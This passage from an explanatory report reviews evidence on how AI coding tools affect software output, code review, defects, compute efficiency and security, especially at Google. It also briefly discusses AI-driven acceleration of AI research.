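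This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding, because the four versions belong to one generation and differ in how they trade speed against depth, rather than each being an advance in capability. Faisal notes that the interview gives no figure for how much the technique helped, and that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation. Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that AI agents now control part of the computing power for Gemini's development and use it to run their own experiments, and that he expected that part to grow. If it does, agents will take over some of the waiting and choosing that a faster programmer can't shorten. The share of computing power they control may therefore be a better early sign of acceleration than any share of code.

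Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress has already sped up there. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. With a twofold speedup, Google and Anthropic would be in clearly different positions, but with a 1.3-fold speedup they might not be, because Google could have judged a speedup of that size not significant.

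## Does more AI-written code mean more software?

In the summer before Pichai gave his first figure, Google's researchers ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI made its engineers faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports the results for 96 engineers who all did the same task. They started with a change containing ten files and 474 lines of code, and had to turn it into a service that stored messages from a fictional product. They edited the code, build files and tests until every test passed. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, used three AI tools: one that completes code, one that adjusts pasted code, and one that edits code from written instructions. The other half switched all three off.

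Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjustment for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI, the estimated time saving was about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted estimate isn't statistically significant, although the simple comparison is (*p* = 0.038). Individual times ranged from 4 minutes to four and a half hours, and a sample of 96 people is too small for a precise estimate with that much variation.

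Randomization rules out that AI users were already faster engineers, which almost none of the later evidence can do. But the trial measured time only until the tests passed, before anyone had reviewed the code. If engineers spend 30% of their time coding, as in the earlier velocity formula, a 21% cut in coding time makes them about 7% faster overall, close to the 10% Google estimated a year later. The trial covered one short task and tools that only made suggestions, so it is weak evidence about agents.

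### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

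AI did not necessarily cause all of that. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. That output rose is more certain than by how much, because estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

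Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall, though the fixes could have repaired either old faults or ones that AI had just introduced. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

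The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Counting reversals misses the same kinds of faults as Google's rollback figures do. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and these data can't support a much stronger conclusion.

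Code review changed much more. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

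These are percentages of a total that had tripled. Reviewers were therefore commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so the amount of commented review per reviewer hardly changed. But the company reached its target partly by letting through a lot of code that no human had reviewed. The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%, which means there were about nine times as many of them.

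### From lines of code to releases

Merging a pull request is only one step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect of AI through six stages. A developer writes lines of code in files, groups the edits into commits, and sends one or more commits for review as a pull request. Accepted pull requests are merged into a repository, which usually holds one project. When the project is ready, someone packages it as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

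The study covers more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's internal data and traces that agents leave in public code to identify when each developer adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose own AI use went undetected. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the other three and matches the paper's cumulative figures.

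| Increase in | Code completion | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

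The headline contrast, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, comes from the last column. It somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the commit figure includes agents that work alone and the release figure does not. Without those agents, commits rise by 145%, still far more than releases. The sums also combine different groups of people, those who adopted completion in 2022 and those who adopted agents in 2025.

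Most of the gain disappears before developers open a pull request. Developers with supervised agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests. Agents write longer code for the same job, and developers have to check it and assemble it into something worth submitting. Other people review the code only after the pull request is opened, so their reviews can contribute only to the later, smaller drop, from 1.65 times as many pull requests to 1.2 times as many releases.

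Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the output it receives, and *σ* how easily that output can replace human effort. They chose *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25 to fit the results for code completion, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. The low *σ* means extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking and integrating it. For 3.28 times as many lines, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%.

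With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only 9.5% if AI did nothing else. Agents have already increased releases by 20%, so they must also be helping with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The formula is a simplification fitted to five numbers, and it doesn't account for developers moving the time they save on writing code to testing and release. But it explains why companies may gain more from speeding up a slow late stage than from generating more code.

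Counting releases can miss gains from AI. If a project publishes a new version every month, it may keep that schedule after its developers adopt AI but put twice as much into each version, and the count would miss the entire gain. The release figures are also less reliable than the others because they cover only the minority of developers who had released something before adopting AI. Of the three agent products the paper lists separately, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases (29%), while the effects for the other two were close to zero.

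Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The Chrome Web Store also received more new extensions, and Google Play had a smaller increase in new apps. Yet total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of these stores. In the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

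The paper takes this as evidence that users gained little from the extra apps, even from those that suited them better than their existing ones. That may be too pessimistic. The share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps still rose if the total grew by more than half, as it probably did. Users may also need longer than three months to find a good app among so many, as the paper acknowledges. But there is no sign yet that the surge in code has produced a similar surge in software that people use.

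In observational data, a tool can also seem to make people more productive because they often adopt new tools just as they start a busy period. To test for this, the paper applies the same analysis to Docker, a popular tool without AI that packages programs to run on any computer. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods may explain some of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

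In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. If the bottleneck is staffing, as this advice implies, a company can fix it without waiting for better models.

### Who reviews the extra code

If the amount of code triples and people spend the same time reviewing it, each line gets a third of the attention, unless AI does part of the reviewing. Companies can also give reviewers more time. Suppose an engineer writes code for 10 hours a week and reviews for 8, and agents cut the writing to 2 hours. Spending the 8 saved hours on review would double the engineer's reviewing time. Review doesn't have to become a bottleneck, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a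 month.

Reviewers elsewhere also report a heavier load. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate had held steady since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

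The largest survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,590 responses from developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Of those who could compare, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One would hope for this shift if AI catches the simpler mistakes, but in interviews with 24 developers, some also described more and larger pull requests, and authors who took too little responsibility for the code they submitted.

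Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI to review code and finding it easier to keep up with the volume. But the people with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI, which could hide a real benefit. Only 9% of those invited responded to the survey, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy.

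*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) suggests another explanation. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests and automated accounts about 5% more, so maintainers' total workload rose. Faster review evidently attracts more work. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring contributors to go through AI review before submitting, which would at least leave the first round of corrections to them.

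### Defects and wasted computing power at Google

The best evidence on the quality of AI-written code at Google is *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company it studied, but its authors work at Google. The company's tools recorded, as engineers worked, whether a person or AI had produced each byte, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished code.

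By 1 April 2026, AI had generated nearly 70% of the submitted code whose origin was known. That share covers all the programming languages in the data and includes code from completion, chat, agents and automated transformations. It excludes outside vendors' code and generated files. Three weeks later, Pichai put the figure at 75%. Tran and colleagues don't mention his figure, but their method is the closest Google has come to publishing a definition of it.

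In C++, a language Google uses where speed matters, AI-generated code more often copied data unnecessarily, reserved memory wastefully, and used hand-written loops where an optimized library function would do. In this invented example, both loops print the same names:

```cpp
for (Customer c : customers) print(c.name);         // copies each customer
for (const Customer& c : customers) print(c.name);  // reads it in place
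```

The first loop passes every test the second passes, but it may copy thousands of bytes to read one name. No one would roll it back, so it wouldn't affect Google's rollback figures either.

Tran and colleagues link AI-generated C++ to more review effort and a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources. They estimated the increase by comparing functions written mostly by AI with functions typed by people, including about 6,000 of each matched by how much engineers had edited them. Engineers may give AI different kinds of functions to write, and matching on edits can't fully correct for that. Still, if mostly AI-written functions accounted for a tenth of Google's computing, a 5–8% increase would add 0.5–0.8% to the total, about as much as AlphaEvolve's scheduling program had saved.

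This weakness is at least partly fixable. When the researchers told a coding agent which problems to avoid, the targeted warnings fell by 11.1% in a test with 50 functions. The improvement is modest, but writing instructions takes much less work than building a better model.

### Defects and security elsewhere

Evidence from open-source projects is more favorable to AI-written code than its reputation suggests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* looked at the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written that commit a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, and two other agents also did better than expected. But developers reverted commits by one of those two, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026), 3.45% of agents' patches contained changes that could break other software, compared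 with 7.40% of human patches. Neither study shows that agents are more careful, because people may keep the riskiest work for themselves. The second study's title also suggests that agents do worse at maintaining existing code, and a company like Google has a lot of existing code to maintain.

Companies that sell tools for engineering teams report worse results. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), CodeRabbit studied 470 pull requests and found 10.83 issues in each one co-authored by AI, on average, and 6.45 in each of the others. This is 1.7 times as many, but AI-written pull requests also tend to be longer. At the company with the mandate, they changed about 56% more lines than others. If the same was true in CodeRabbit's sample, AI's code had only about 8% more issues per line, though reviewers would still have to deal with all the extra issues in each pull request.

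Length is a less likely explanation for Faros AI's data. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. Bugs rose much less than output in that study, but *Vibe Coding* reports that in Faros AI's 2026 data on 22,000 developers, defects and incidents per pull request rose several times faster than the number of completed tasks. He and colleagues found no such deterioration, and it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the companies, the measures or the newer tools.

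Security flaws are a particular concern because insecure code can pass its tests and work normally until someone attacks it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early study in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a later test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, and newer and larger models did no better. Such tests use tasks chosen because they are easy to get wrong, and they measure code before anyone has reviewed it, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much submitted code is insecure, at Google or anywhere else.

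Agents that run tests also correct some of their mistakes before anyone else sees them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session records of one program that Claude had written entirely. The model wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them it introduced an error that it corrected before the commit. Four of these errors were in the program and eight in its tests. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much a study of finished commits can miss, and why tests need review too.

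### Which results apply to Google

The gains in output may be smaller at Google than in these studies. At the company with the mandate, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Much of Google's code dates from well before 2022. In the GitHub study, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active developers and 62% among the most active, and Google's full-time engineers are more like the second group. But Google has the advantage of models trained on its own code.

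Google should not see the same ninefold growth in code that no human has reviewed as long as it keeps its rule that an engineer approves almost every change. But complaints on Memegen about huge changes suggest that Google faces the same pressure that produced that growth. With the rule in place, the pressure is more likely to lead to longer waits or to approvals without much reading.

Google's tests and security scans should catch many of the flaws found in studies of raw AI output. They offer less protection against code that works but is wasteful or hard to maintain. Tran and colleagues found higher costs despite Google's standard review and analysis, so this is the one quality problem that certainly applies at Google.

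The app-store results probably apply least to Google. A new app from an unknown developer has to find its first users, while an improvement to Google Maps reaches people who already have the app. So Google can get people to use its extra code more easily than most developers can, if the code does something users want. But its engineers still have to decide what to build, test it with users and release it safely, and judging by the GitHub evidence, these steps will absorb much of the gain.
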